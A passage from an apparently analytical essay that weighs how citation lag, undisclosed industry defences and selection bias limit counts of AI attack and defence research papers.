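Citation lag affects Zhang's count most. In that count, both attack and defence papers appear to decline after 2022, when the other counts rise. SoKs take time to write and review, so recent papers have had little chance to be cited in one. Zhang warns against reading the decline as a real slowdown, and for the same reason the data can't show whether ChatGPT changed the balance between attack and defence. Conference counts have a shorter lag, because papers must first pass peer review. In 2023, only three of the 15 papers on vulnerabilities in Mozes and colleagues' survey had done so, and a count of accepted papers would have missed the other 12.

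Companies have good reason to keep their defences private, since a detailed description may help an attacker. Zhang cites a SoK on stealing models from phones and other devices that reports no known industry defences against several kinds of theft. Such defences may not exist, or companies may not have described them. If the spread of chatbots led companies to hire large safety teams that published little, defence work could have grown as fast as attack research without appearing in any of the four counts.

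Any bias in the choice of papers is the hardest problem to correct, because its direction is unknown. Promptfoo's database covers attacks and vulnerabilities, so it can't show whether research on defences kept pace. Iyer and colleagues argue that a bias towards popular subjects would strengthen their finding about gaps in benchmarks, because it would make neglected subjects look better covered than they are. Their argument doesn't extend to trends. A constant bias would leave the change in shares roughly intact, but one that shifted between 2023 and 2026 could create or hide a trend. Anyone with the list of papers could check for a shift by drawing a random sample of attack papers from each year on arXiv and testing whether the database includes the same proportion of those on jailbreaks as of those on attacks on agents.
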